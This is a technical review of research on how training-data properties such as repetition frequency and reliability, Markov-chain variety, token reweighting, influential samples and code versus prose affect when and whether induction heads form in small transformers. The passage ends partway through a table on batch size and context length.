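In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) assigned new labels at random in every sequence so that memorising them would not help. Each sequence had only two labelled characters, one of which matched the final character. Their attention-only model had two layers, with eight heads in the second. At first it gave the two labels about equal probability. Then the loss dropped abruptly, induction heads formed and accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%. One earlier occurrence of the final character is therefore enough for induction heads to form if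 every sequence contains one and copying its label is always right. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) also reports that an induction head formed on data with a single match per sequence.

All eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some extent, although the task required only one. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy alone, and with that head removed, the other seven also did. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with a single active second-layer head, it still learned the task, but later. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how much repetition the data contain, since a model may form more of them than it needs.

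Singh and colleagues also held selected activations fixed during training, which let them separate three parts of the circuit. These parts develop gradually, and their interaction produces the abrupt drop. One part copies the attended label to the output, a step that earlier work had often treated as easy. Changes to the data affect when the drop happens, and their effects on the separate parts help explain why.

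### Pairs common to the corpus and pairs specific to one sequence

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, combined memorising and copying in text. They generated sequences of 256 characters from the bigram frequencies of a small Shakespeare dataset, except that each of a few trigger characters always has the same successor within a sequence. These successors are chosen anew for each sequence, so "a" might always be followed by "b" in one and by "s" in another. The model can memorise the ordinary bigrams, but it can predict a trigger's successor reliably only by copying the character that followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

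A two-layer Transformer predicted the successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. To follow the learning step by step, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model by freezing its embeddings and several of its matrices. The simplified model learned the corpus-wide bigrams first and the induction head later.

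Three changes to the data could delay the induction head:

- **Fewer triggers.** Each sequence then offers fewer successors to copy.
- **Rare triggers.** They have the same effect, because a rare character seldom recurs.
- **Triggers that vary between sequences.** The second layer then has to learn to match many more characters.

Bietti and colleagues suspect that the head is slower to learn what to write when triggers are fewer or rarer, and slower to learn where to attend when triggers vary.

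Varying the triggers also produced a more general head, which responded to any repeated character. With constant triggers, the head responded only to those characters. A prefix-matching test on random tokens would probably miss most of what this narrower head does, so a low score does not prove that the data failed to produce copying.

Bietti and colleagues also froze different parts of the model for the first 300 steps to see which must learn first. The second-layer attention weights learned nothing until the head's output matrix had learned to raise the probability of the characters it attends to. This matrix can learn while attention is still uniform, because a recurring trigger's successor is certain to be somewhere in the context, whereas other characters may not be. Once attending to a character raises its predicted probability, attending to the right one lowers the loss. Bietti and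 colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps can build the circuit, one each for the output matrix, second-layer attention and first-layer attention.

When the copied character conflicted with the memorised bigrams, the model usually predicted the copied character. If that character was already among the most likely bigram predictions, the model tended to rely on the bigrams. This supports the stricter count of repetition in *Structural Inference*, which leaves out pairs that are common throughout the corpus.

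### Selecting natural text by its repetition

Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition in real text. They trained a two-layer version of GPT-2, with eight heads per layer, feed-forward layers and about 50 million parameters, on a single pass through a billion tokens of CC-100. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which repeated pairs are very rare. But a shorter context also gives the model fewer tokens per training step, so this result does not isolate the effect of repetition.

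They therefore kept the context length fixed, cut the text into chunks and varied the share of chunks with at least one repeated pair. Inserting or deleting pairs would have broken the syntax, so they selected chunks by whether they already contained a repeated pair. The chunks were 64 tokens long, short enough that many had no repeated pair.

No induction head formed when only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair. Above that, a larger share of such chunks made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply (a rank correlation of 0.93) and end higher. The share's correlation with when the rise began was −0.64, which was not significant, but there were so few models that a real effect could have gone undetected.

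Selecting chunks leaves each one natural but may change the mix of text. Chunks without a repeated pair probably contain fewer names, lists and set phrases than others. The method also treats a chunk with one repeated pair the same as a chunk with ten.

### The boundary between frequency and reliability

To control repetition more precisely, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the bigram frequencies of CC-100, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Each sequence has 64 tokens. The first half contains no repeats, and the second half has a chosen repetition frequency (how often tokens recur) and reliability (how often the same token follows a repeated one). They trained one model on each of the 60 combinations of ten frequencies (0.01 to 0.9) and six reliabilities (0.1 to 0.9).

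They then fitted a curve to the highest prefix-matching score in each model:

score = σ( 4.299 × (0.472 ln frequency + 1.251 ln reliability + 2.322) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The score is 0.5 when the inner bracket is zero, which gives the boundary

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
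| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Multiplying the frequency by 90 thus reduces the required reliability by a factor of only about 5.5. The boundary marks a fitted score of 0.5, and weaker heads exist below it. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the fitted score is only 0.24, but Aoyama and colleagues still found an induction head. The curve's typical error is about 0.14. They had only one model for each combination of frequency and reliability, so they could not measure how much chance affects the results near the boundary.

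Reliability counts for more than twice as much as frequency in the fit. An induction head formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the two values swapped, although 9% of tokens complete a recurring pair in both cases. A likely reason is the cost of wrong copies. Suppose that, without copying, the model gives the earlier successor a probability q. If copying is right with probability r, the most it can lower the loss on a recurring token is

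r ln(r / q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / (1 − q))

With q = 0.01, the gain is 3.8 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.14 at a reliability of 0.1. Multiplying by the frequencies gives an average gain per token of 0.38 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. When repetition is frequent but unreliable, the model has more chances to copy but gains much less from each one.

The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text:

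| Corpus, 64-token contexts | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The fitted curve gives a score below 0.001 for CC-100, yet Aoyama and colleagues' models formed induction heads on CC-100 with 64-token contexts. The mismatch arises partly because the generated text has repeats only in its second half. But even in the second half of a CC-100 context, frequency is only about 0.24 and reliability about 0.08, judging from the averages for 32 and 64 tokens.

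Averages probably hide the repetition that matters for forming an induction head. The generated text has the same target reliability for every token. In real text, each piece of a rare surname is nearly always followed by the same token when it recurs, while "the" rarely is. A head can form by copying the surnames even if tokens such as "the" pull the average reliability far below the boundary. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate imitates language well. Their boundary is good evidence that reliability matters more than frequency, but two averages aren't enough to predict whether a real corpus will produce an induction head.

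### Dependence between tokens, skew and categories

Aoyama and colleagues next replaced the CC-100 frequencies with nine artificial transition matrices. These differ in three ways:

- whether the current token affects which token comes next
- whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors
- whether overall token frequencies are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian

Three of the twelve combinations are impossible because all tokens have the same successors when the current token has no effect. The sequences again had an enforced amount of repetition.

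| Frequency and reliability | Current token affects the next (six matrices) | No effect (three matrices) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only with Zipfian frequencies and categories | No induction heads |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Induction heads for all six | No induction heads |

Skew and categories mattered only near the boundary, where copying barely helps. Aoyama and colleagues included categories because induction heads can also copy abstract patterns, such as a colour followed by an object. They note that Chan and colleagues also found skew important. The two results differ, however, because skew in the image task weakened copying and was useful because it let memorising exist alongside copying.

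The bottom right cell of the table is surprising because, at a reliability of 0.9, copying is right nine times out of ten, whatever the matrix. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens if the next token does not depend on the current one. But they acknowledge that enforcing repetition creates such a dependence within each sequence.

Besides the prefix-matching score in the table, they measured how much a head raises the logit of the correct token, how often the model completes a repeated pair, and how highly it ranks the correct token. On these measures, unlike on prefix matching, some models trained without dependence between neighbouring tokens scored high when repetition was strong. These models apparently copy in some way that the prefix-matching score does not detect. A head might attend one position too late, where a previous-token head has stored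 information about the right token, but this is only a guess. Dependence between neighbouring tokens is therefore necessary at most for heads with the standard attention pattern, not for copying in general.

The evidence is stronger that some repetition is necessary. The measures broadly agreed on which combinations in the 60-model grid produced no copying, although accuracy changed more gradually near the boundary.

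### Training on a limited number of Markov chains

The variety of the training data matters as well as the repetition within each sequence. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer, with an attention block and a feed-forward block in each layer, on sequences generated from K random transition tables over ten symbols. A model trained this way can store the tables, identify which one produced a sequence and predict from that table's stored probabilities. This takes fewer tokens than estimating the probabilities by counting, but it works only for tables seen in training.

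| Number of tables | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The model memorises the tables, and no induction head forms |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head forms, then fades as the model memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | An induction head forms and remains |

The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head or memorisation develops faster. The induction head takes about the same number of steps to form regardless of the number of tables, but memorising takes longer when there are more tables. The mechanism that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output. It then receives more of the gradient, and the other stalls. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) had already proposed that a difference in learning speed explains such transitions.

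Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation without changing the sequences. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of previous-token attention, which the induction head needs, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the model the identity of each table. At K = 94, they also trained 64 models that differed only in their random seeds. Some formed an induction head early, and others formed none within 50,000 steps. Near the threshold, one model per dataset therefore isn't enough to tell whether the outcome was due to the data or to chance.

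The upper threshold appears to reflect the model's capacity. As K approaches 7,000, the induction head lasts longer before memorising overtakes it, and extrapolating the fitted curve gives an infinite time at about that value. A separate estimate, based on the share of tables the model memorises, gives a limit of about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second feed-forward block lowered the limit by a factor of ten. The same data could therefore produce a lasting induction head in a small model and a temporary one in a larger model.

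Chan and colleagues also saw copying decline during long training runs. A model without an induction head at the end of training may have had one earlier, so comparing datasets requires checkpoints from throughout training.

In both the memorising and induction circuits, a first-layer head attends to the previous token. In the memorising circuit, the second layer then averages over the whole sequence instead of attending to matches, and the feed-forward blocks turn this average into a prediction. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the average's role by replacing one sequence's average with another's, which made the model predict from the other sequence's table. Finding a previous-token head is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned induction.

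Gibson and colleagues also identified a small regularity in the data that helps the induction circuit start to form. In their chains, a symbol recurs two places later about 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 10%. Attending to the previous token therefore helps a little even before the second layer can match anything. When they removed this regularity in a simplified attention-only model by resampling the second-to-last symbol, previous-token attention grew more slowly at first, with the square of training time instead of linearly. Phrases such as "step by step" could have a similar effect in text.

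### Repetition within a context and across training examples

A token pair can recur within one context, or the same text can appear in many training examples. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies these two kinds of repetition separately, in a task where the model must learn to attend to one relevant token among many. In-context repetition places the relevant token at several positions in the sequence. Cross-sample repetition makes one particular token relevant in an unusually large share of sequences. The paper finds that repetition can make attention concentrate on the right position much earlier in training.

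In language models, however, repeated examples can harm induction heads. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one half its size, although 90% of its training tokens were still unique. The repetition disproportionately harmed copying and induction heads. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the harm from repeating a whole dataset grows faster than the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets.

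These results fit the experiments on fixed Markov chains. A model trained on a passage often enough can memorise it and no longer has to copy from the context. Repeated examples can also cause both the speed-up and the harm, by helping attention settle early and favouring memorisation later.

The first half of the induction circuit also needs enough distinct examples. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer to copy the previous token. With fewer than about 300 training sequences, attention stayed spread over the whole context, and above that number it shifted abruptly towards the previous token.

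Code probably contains both kinds of repetition. A variable name that recurs within a function favours copying, while a licence header that appears in thousands of files favours memorising. Frequency and reliability measure only repetition within a context, so two corpora with the same frequency and reliability can produce different heads if one contains more duplicated files.

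## Changing the training text and retraining

Retraining on altered text is the most direct way to test whether a property of the text causes a head to form. Researchers keep the architecture and training settings the same and change only the text, or how much weight each part of it gets in training. If the heads differ by more than they normally do between random seeds, the change in the data is the likely cause.

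Altering natural text usually changes several properties at once. For example, deleting the most repetitive documents also deletes a lot of code and markup. A good experiment therefore includes a control in which researchers change an equal amount of randomly chosen text.

### Reweighting the tokens that induction heads predict

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, retrained the two-layer attention-only model from the earlier sections. They chose what to change with the help of susceptibilities, which measure how each head responds to a small shift in the data. If χ is the matrix of these responses, with one row per head and one column per token, then for small shifts

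change in the heads = χ × change in the weights of the tokens

*Structural Inference* used such a matrix to study an existing model. Wang and Murfet started from the change they wanted in the heads and solved for the change in the data. The matrix breaks down into pairs of patterns, one across heads and one across tokens. Shifting the data along a pair's token pattern moves the heads along its head pattern.

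The second pair is the principal component that distinguishes the induction circuit from the other heads. Its token pattern contrasts induction patterns, which score negative, with word endings. For example, in a scientific abstract about the enzyme "cytosolic phospholipase A2alpha", rare biological terms score strongly negative, but only from their second appearance onward. Reweighting tokens according to this score should be enough to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit.

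The experiment had three steps:

1. Using the original trained model, Wang and Murfet computed 16 susceptibilities, one per head, for every token in about 4,000 training steps' worth of text.
2. They combined the 16 values into a single score on the second component.
3. They trained new models, multiplying the loss on each token by a weight that depended on its score.

| Setting | Weight at a score of −2 or lower | Weight at −1 | Weight at 0 or higher |
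|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

Each setting had four models, trained with different seeds. Training lasted up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the induction circuit normally forms, so the models saw the same text about five times. Repeated text can weaken induction heads, but here it affected all four settings equally.

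At weight 0, almost no induction heads formed, and the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of the baseline values. Weights of 2 and 4 made induction heads form earlier and reach higher prefix-matching scores. The baseline models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while the weight-4 models often had three. Previous-token heads changed similarly. Wang and Murfet describe the number of heads only in these general terms, so the near absence of induction heads at weight 0 is the stronger result.

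Setting the weight to 0 also somewhat changed the heads' responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. At weights 2 and 4, the final responses to other patterns stayed close to the baseline. Wang and Murfet also compared one model per setting on the original, unweighted text. The baseline had the lowest loss and the model with weight 0 had the highest. Most of the loss curves separated at about the time the induction circuit normally forms, which suggests that much of the difference comes from that circuit. The curve for weight 4 separated earlier, possibly because the circuit formed earlier and the weighting was more extreme.

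The score contrasts two kinds of token, so it does not isolate induction patterns perfectly. Word endings with positive scores kept a weight of 1 in every setting. But the last piece of a repeated name is both a word ending and part of an induction pattern, so its score may lie in between. If so, it would still have counted in part at weight 0.

The text was the same in all four settings, so its repetition frequency and reliability did not change. Even at weight 0, the model still read every repeated name. Only the benefit of predicting the repeated tokens changed. The experiment therefore shows that the loss on these tokens drives the formation of induction heads, but not which property of the text matters. The result is also less surprising given that Wang and Murfet picked the tokens using a model that already had induction heads. They do not report a control that reweighted the same number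 of random tokens.

The method is expensive. Computing the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

### Editing spaces, braces and parentheses

Wang and Murfet also edited the training text in two ways that affect code in particular. In the first experiment, they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, which removes most indentation. After retraining, the spaces no longer formed the orderly group that Wang and colleagues had found on the susceptibility map in *Embryology of a Language Model*. Compared with the original model, the retrained model had slightly higher loss on the original text but nearly the same loss on text without runs of spaces, so the edit apparently did little other damage.

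The second experiment replaced half of all closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 of them. A new group appeared on the map, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. Both edits changed the model's response to code-like text as expected. However, the maps combine the responses of all 16 heads, so they don't show whether any single head changed its role.

A third experiment tested whether the data can determine which of two methods a model learns. The task was to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data contained no sequences like `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing the model on the excluded sequences shows which method it learned, because only a model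 that checks nesting rejects them.

Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that affected the two methods differently, then generated more of them. They trained 100 models on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More nested sequences with two extra closing parentheses | 0.004 |
| More sequences whose counts differ by two | 0.497 |

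With the first kind of added example, all 100 models learned to compare counts, even though both methods classify these examples correctly. The second kind shifted more models towards checking nesting. Wang and Murfet had meant these examples to make comparing counts more complex, as measured by the local learning coefficient, but the examples made checking nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for a theory that assumes small shifts.

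### Tracing a head to individual training samples

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studies four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. These models have feed-forward layers and train on ordinary text from the Pile. The paper estimates how much each training sample contributes to one chosen head, then tests the estimates by retraining.

The estimate comes from influence functions, a statistical method for predicting how a trained model would change if one sample counted slightly more. For a training sample z and a measure f of what the head does,

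influence(z) = − ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the head's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Extra emphasis on z would move the weights in the direction −H⁻¹ ∇loss(z), and the product of this term with ∇f is the resulting change in f.

For example, suppose a head has only one weight. If the loss on z has a gradient of −0.2 and the curvature is 4, extra emphasis on z raises the weight at a rate of 0.2/4 = 0.05. If f has a gradient of 3, then f rises at a rate of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. This influence is positive, so the sample should help the head form.

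For induction heads, f is the amount the head directly adds to the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. For previous-token heads, f is the average attention to the previous token. The curvature matrix is too large to invert exactly, so Chen and colleagues used a standard approximation. They also considered only the chosen head's own weights, so their method does not count the help a sample gives an induction head by improving the previous-token head it depends on.

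Scoring all of the Pile would have taken too much compute, so the researchers scored every sample from the period when the head forms. For the 14-million-parameter model, this meant about a million samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999.

### Deleting and duplicating the most influential samples

Chen and colleagues retrained the models in two ways. In one, they deleted the most influential samples by ignoring their gradients. In the other, they duplicated those samples by inserting extra copies at a fixed training step. Each experiment had a control that used the same number of random samples, which matters especially for duplication because extra samples mean extra training.

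They say they changed at most 10% of the samples. For the 14-million-parameter model, they changed 100,000 of 1,024,000. For the largest model, the figure was 100,000 duplicated samples out of 819,200, or about 12%, slightly over the stated limit.

Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the rise in the target head's score, while duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating random samples had little effect. These results held for both induction heads and previous-token heads. The scores eventually reached similar levels with or without the changes, so the selected samples affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed.

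Samples chosen for one induction head also affected others. In the smallest model, their estimated influence was about ten times as high on induction heads as on most other heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker after the data changed, while others became stronger. Tracking only one head in a larger model can therefore exaggerate the overall effect on copying.

Chen and colleagues also tested the smallest model on texts in which a random sequence A B C appeared once and then A B appeared again. They ablated the head and measured how much the logit of C fell. The deletion, duplication and control models ranked in the same order on this measure as on the prefix-matching score, which indicates that the changes affected the model's predictions as well as its attention.

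### Why one change prevented induction heads and the other delayed them

Wang and Murfet nearly prevented induction heads from forming, while Chen and colleagues only delayed them. The main reason is probably that Wang and Murfet removed more of the useful training signal. At weight 0, no token with a strong induction score counted at any point in training. Chen and colleagues removed about a tenth of the samples for only part of training, and the remaining samples still contained many repeated names and phrases.

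In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. High-influence samples were spread evenly over training. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, the replacements worked better than random samples. The head's rapid growth therefore did not depend on a few particular documents appearing at a particular time.

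In another test, they ignored a random 95% of the samples, and the induction score still rose noticeably. This removed far more text than the targeted deletion but left the mix of text unchanged, so the remaining 5% would still have favoured induction on average.

Wang and Murfet stopped training at about 20,000 steps, so induction heads might still have formed later from the weaker patterns that kept some weight. They themselves write of delaying or preventing the heads. The models also differ in size and architecture. Applying both methods to the same model would be the clearest way to settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

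### What the influential samples contain

When Chen and colleagues read the top-ranked samples, they found highly repetitive text:

- XML files with long blocks of encoded data between nearly identical tags
- program code, such as a PHP class that uses the word "subject" several times
- LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical papers
- database rows and machine-generated logs
- meaningless strings, such as "Aczg" repeated many times

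These examples fit the idea that code and markup help induction heads form. But they are only the top-ranked examples, so they do not show how much of the total influence comes from code and how much from prose. A small amount of very repetitive markup could fill the top ranks even if ordinary prose, which is far more common, contributed more overall.

Repetition also doesn't explain everything about the ranking. Chen and colleagues made a stricter control whose samples matched the selected ones in two-token and three-token sequences, entropy and subject domain. Duplicating the selected samples still had a larger effect. The influence score must therefore capture something beyond these properties. It could be longer repeated passages or repetition across greater distances, but the control doesn't show what it is.

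They then tested whether artificial text with the same structure would work. They gave the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. They added between 10,000 and 100,000 generated samples to each model's training and measured the induction score at the end of the formation period.

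| Model | Baseline score | Score with generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |
| 160 million, templates from its own influential samples | 0.508 | 0.521 |

The gains are about 0.05 in the first four rows. Since duplicating natural samples did not raise the final scores, these gains are probably a head start too. Templates from the smallest model worked better in the largest model than the largest model's own templates, which suggests that the useful structure is similar across these sizes.

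In the smallest model, generated samples worked better than influential natural ones when Chen and colleagues added up to 50,000, but natural samples worked better at 100,000. They attribute this to 900 templates providing too little variety for that many samples. Adding the generated text did not noticeably harm general language modelling or recall of facts.

### Whether in-context learning changes too

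Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in general, including tasks beyond literal copying. Chen and colleagues present their retraining experiments as causal evidence for this link. When they made induction heads form sooner by duplicating samples, the in-context learning score improved sooner, and when they delayed the heads' formation, it improved later.

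The experiment shows that the data affected both the heads and the score, but not that the heads caused the change in the score. Repetitive samples could also train other components to use the context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible.

The term "in-context learning" also covers two different abilities. One is predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, which the score measures. The other is few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then ask for the opposite of an eleventh.

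Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two abilities in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that few-shot learning depends mainly on function vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. To identify these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

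Some heads score high as both induction heads and function vector heads, so ablating induction heads can also remove function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated each kind while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function vector heads then reduced few-shot accuracy substantially, while removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

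By contrast, the difference between early and late losses depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Chen and colleagues used this kind of measure, so their result does not directly conflict with the few-shot finding, but it does not support a claim about few-shot learning either.

There is still some tension between the two papers. In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads changed the loss difference no more than removing random heads did. Three of the four models that Chen and colleagues retrained are in this range. The results may differ because retraining changes the whole model, whereas ablation removes only the chosen heads. Timing may also explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues measured the score while the heads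 were forming and Yin and Steinhardt ablated finished models.

Induction heads could still contribute to few-shot learning indirectly. In Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appear at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads have high induction scores early in training, which later fall. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. Chen and colleagues altered only about the first 2,000 steps of training, before function vector heads appear.

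### How gaps in sorted lists divide work between two heads

In the experiments so far, the data affected how many heads of one kind formed and when. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) show that data can also determine how two heads share a task. They trained a one-layer attention-only model with two heads to sort lists, usually of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The property that mattered was the gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list (for example, the list 3, 5, 8 has gaps of 2 and 3).

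Depending on the gaps, the heads settled into one of three main arrangements:

- **Splitting the numbers.** Each head copies numbers from its own ranges.
- **Copying and suppressing.** One head copies all numbers, and the other lowers the logits of the numbers it attends to, which slightly adjusts the prediction.
- **One head sorting.** The second head's weights shrink until it contributes almost nothing.

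In one series of datasets, Urdshals and Urdshals kept the average gap close to 5 and the smallest gap at 2 while raising the largest gap allowed:

| Largest gap allowed | Variance of the gaps | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | 3.9 to 6.8 | One head sorting |
| 12 to 19 | 7.6 to 10.5 | Copying and suppressing |
| 21 to 27 | 10.8 to 11.0 | Splitting the numbers |

They explain this by how much a second head helps. When the gaps vary little, one head sorts almost as well as two, so weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, shrinks the other. When the gaps vary more, the second head helps enough for training to keep it. When models split the numbers into ranges, a smaller average gap leads to more and smaller ranges, probably because a head has to distinguish numbers that are closer together.

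The average and variance of the gaps do not fully determine the outcome, however. Lists of 10 numbers with an average gap of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7 produced copying and suppressing, while lists of 21 numbers with nearly the same values, 2.4 and 2.9, produced splitting. The length of the lists or the exact distribution of gaps must matter too. Urdshals and Urdshals also expect the boundaries to depend on the strength of weight decay, which they did not vary systematically. Different seeds sometimes gave different arrangements on the same data.

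The order of the training data can have a lasting effect. A model that split the numbers switched to copying and suppressing after further training on lists with small gaps. A model that had already learned copying and suppressing did not switch back after training on the original lists. The same may be true of language models, in which case a head's role would depend partly on text from early in training, not only on the overall mix.

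This model is much simpler than a language model, and its heads copy numbers by size instead of matching repeated tokens. The result is evidence that a simple statistic of the data can change how heads divide their work, but it can't be used to estimate how training on code or prose would change it.

### Training on code alone and on prose alone

The most obvious experiment would be to train two identical small Transformers, one on code and one on prose, and compare their heads. No published study appears to make this comparison. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained language models on code and then tested them on natural language, but those models were LSTMs, which have no attention heads of this type.

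In the closest match, *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained the same 12-layer, 127-million-parameter model separately on five kinds of data. Three were ordinary text in English, German and Turkish. For the fourth, they replaced each English word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The fifth was Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of 64 bracket types in which every opening bracket eventually closes but different types may cross, as in `( [ ) ]`.

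The models trained on natural language or parts of speech formed induction heads. The bracket model formed no induction heads and only a few previous-token heads, probably because what followed a bracket earlier poorly predicts what follows it next, which makes copying unreliable even though all 128 tokens recur often. The model trained on parts of speech shows that induction heads can form without names or rare words to copy, as long as the order of the tokens is regular enough.

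The bracket result suggests that the brackets in code would not produce induction heads on their own. Real code also contains recurring variable names and expressions, and its brackets normally nest without crossing, so a model trained only on code could behave quite differently.

Fittschen and colleagues then trained each model further on new English text, after resetting its embeddings, output layer and tokeniser. Models that already had induction heads kept using them. When the researchers continued training the same English model with three seeds, the sets of induction heads overlapped by 83% on average, compared with zero for models that started from the same random weights.

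Existing induction heads also gave the models an early advantage. After 10 million words of the new text, the best English model had 45% lower perplexity than a randomly initialised model. The reduction was 20% for the best part-of-speech model and 11% for the best bracket model. To test whether the induction circuit caused this advantage, Fittschen and colleagues copied the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from an English model into an otherwise random one. After 30 million words, this recovered 79% of the full model's advantage, compared with 37% when they copied the first layer and six random heads. The advantage shrank once the randomly initialised model formed its own induction heads.

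An induction head can therefore form on one kind of text and later work on another. Comparing models trained only on code with models trained only on prose would show whether each kind of text can produce the head on its own.

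## Ruling out causes other than the data

Two models trained on different text can develop different heads for reasons unrelated to the text. Architecture, batch size, context length and random seed all affect whether and when an induction head forms. A comparison of models trained on code with models trained on prose has to keep these factors the same or measure their effects.

### Architecture

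Experiments on architecture go back to 2022, when Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads, showed no bump, and gained little from a longer context.

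Adding a layer also adds heads and parameters, so depth alone is a crude test. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed only how the heads compute their keys. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. In "the cat sat . the", a value of s close to 0 makes the key at "cat" almost entirely the key of the earlier "the". A first-layer head can then match that key with the current "the" and copy "cat" without a previous-token head.

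With smeared keys, one-layer models also learned to use a long context, and models with two or more layers learned to do so earlier than usual. A small change to the architecture can therefore produce differences that a researcher might attribute to the data.

Olsson and colleagues also checked two other explanations for the abrupt change. It did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and it also occurred when they trained some of the small models on a second dataset. The abrupt change is therefore not peculiar to one corpus, though the corpus may still affect when it happens.

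One-layer models are also a useful control. If a one-layer model trained on code scores high on prefix matching, the test is probably measuring something other than induction.

### Batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts when induction heads form from the training settings alone. They used 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score and took the end of the flat first segment as the point of formation. The result was

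updates = e^13.26 / (batch^0.37 × context^0.62)

where "batch" is the number of sequences per update and "context" is the number of tokens per sequence. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, this gives

574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800 updates

Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the head starts to form after about 46 million tokens.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. A stricter test was to fit the formula on 28 of the models and predict the other seven. Over five such tests, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates. Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97).

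Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the combinations with three seeds each. For the observed values below, we assume that their paper lists the averages over seeds as base-10 logarithms, the reading that fits its other figures.

| Batch | Context | Updates, formula | Updates, observed | Tokens, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million |
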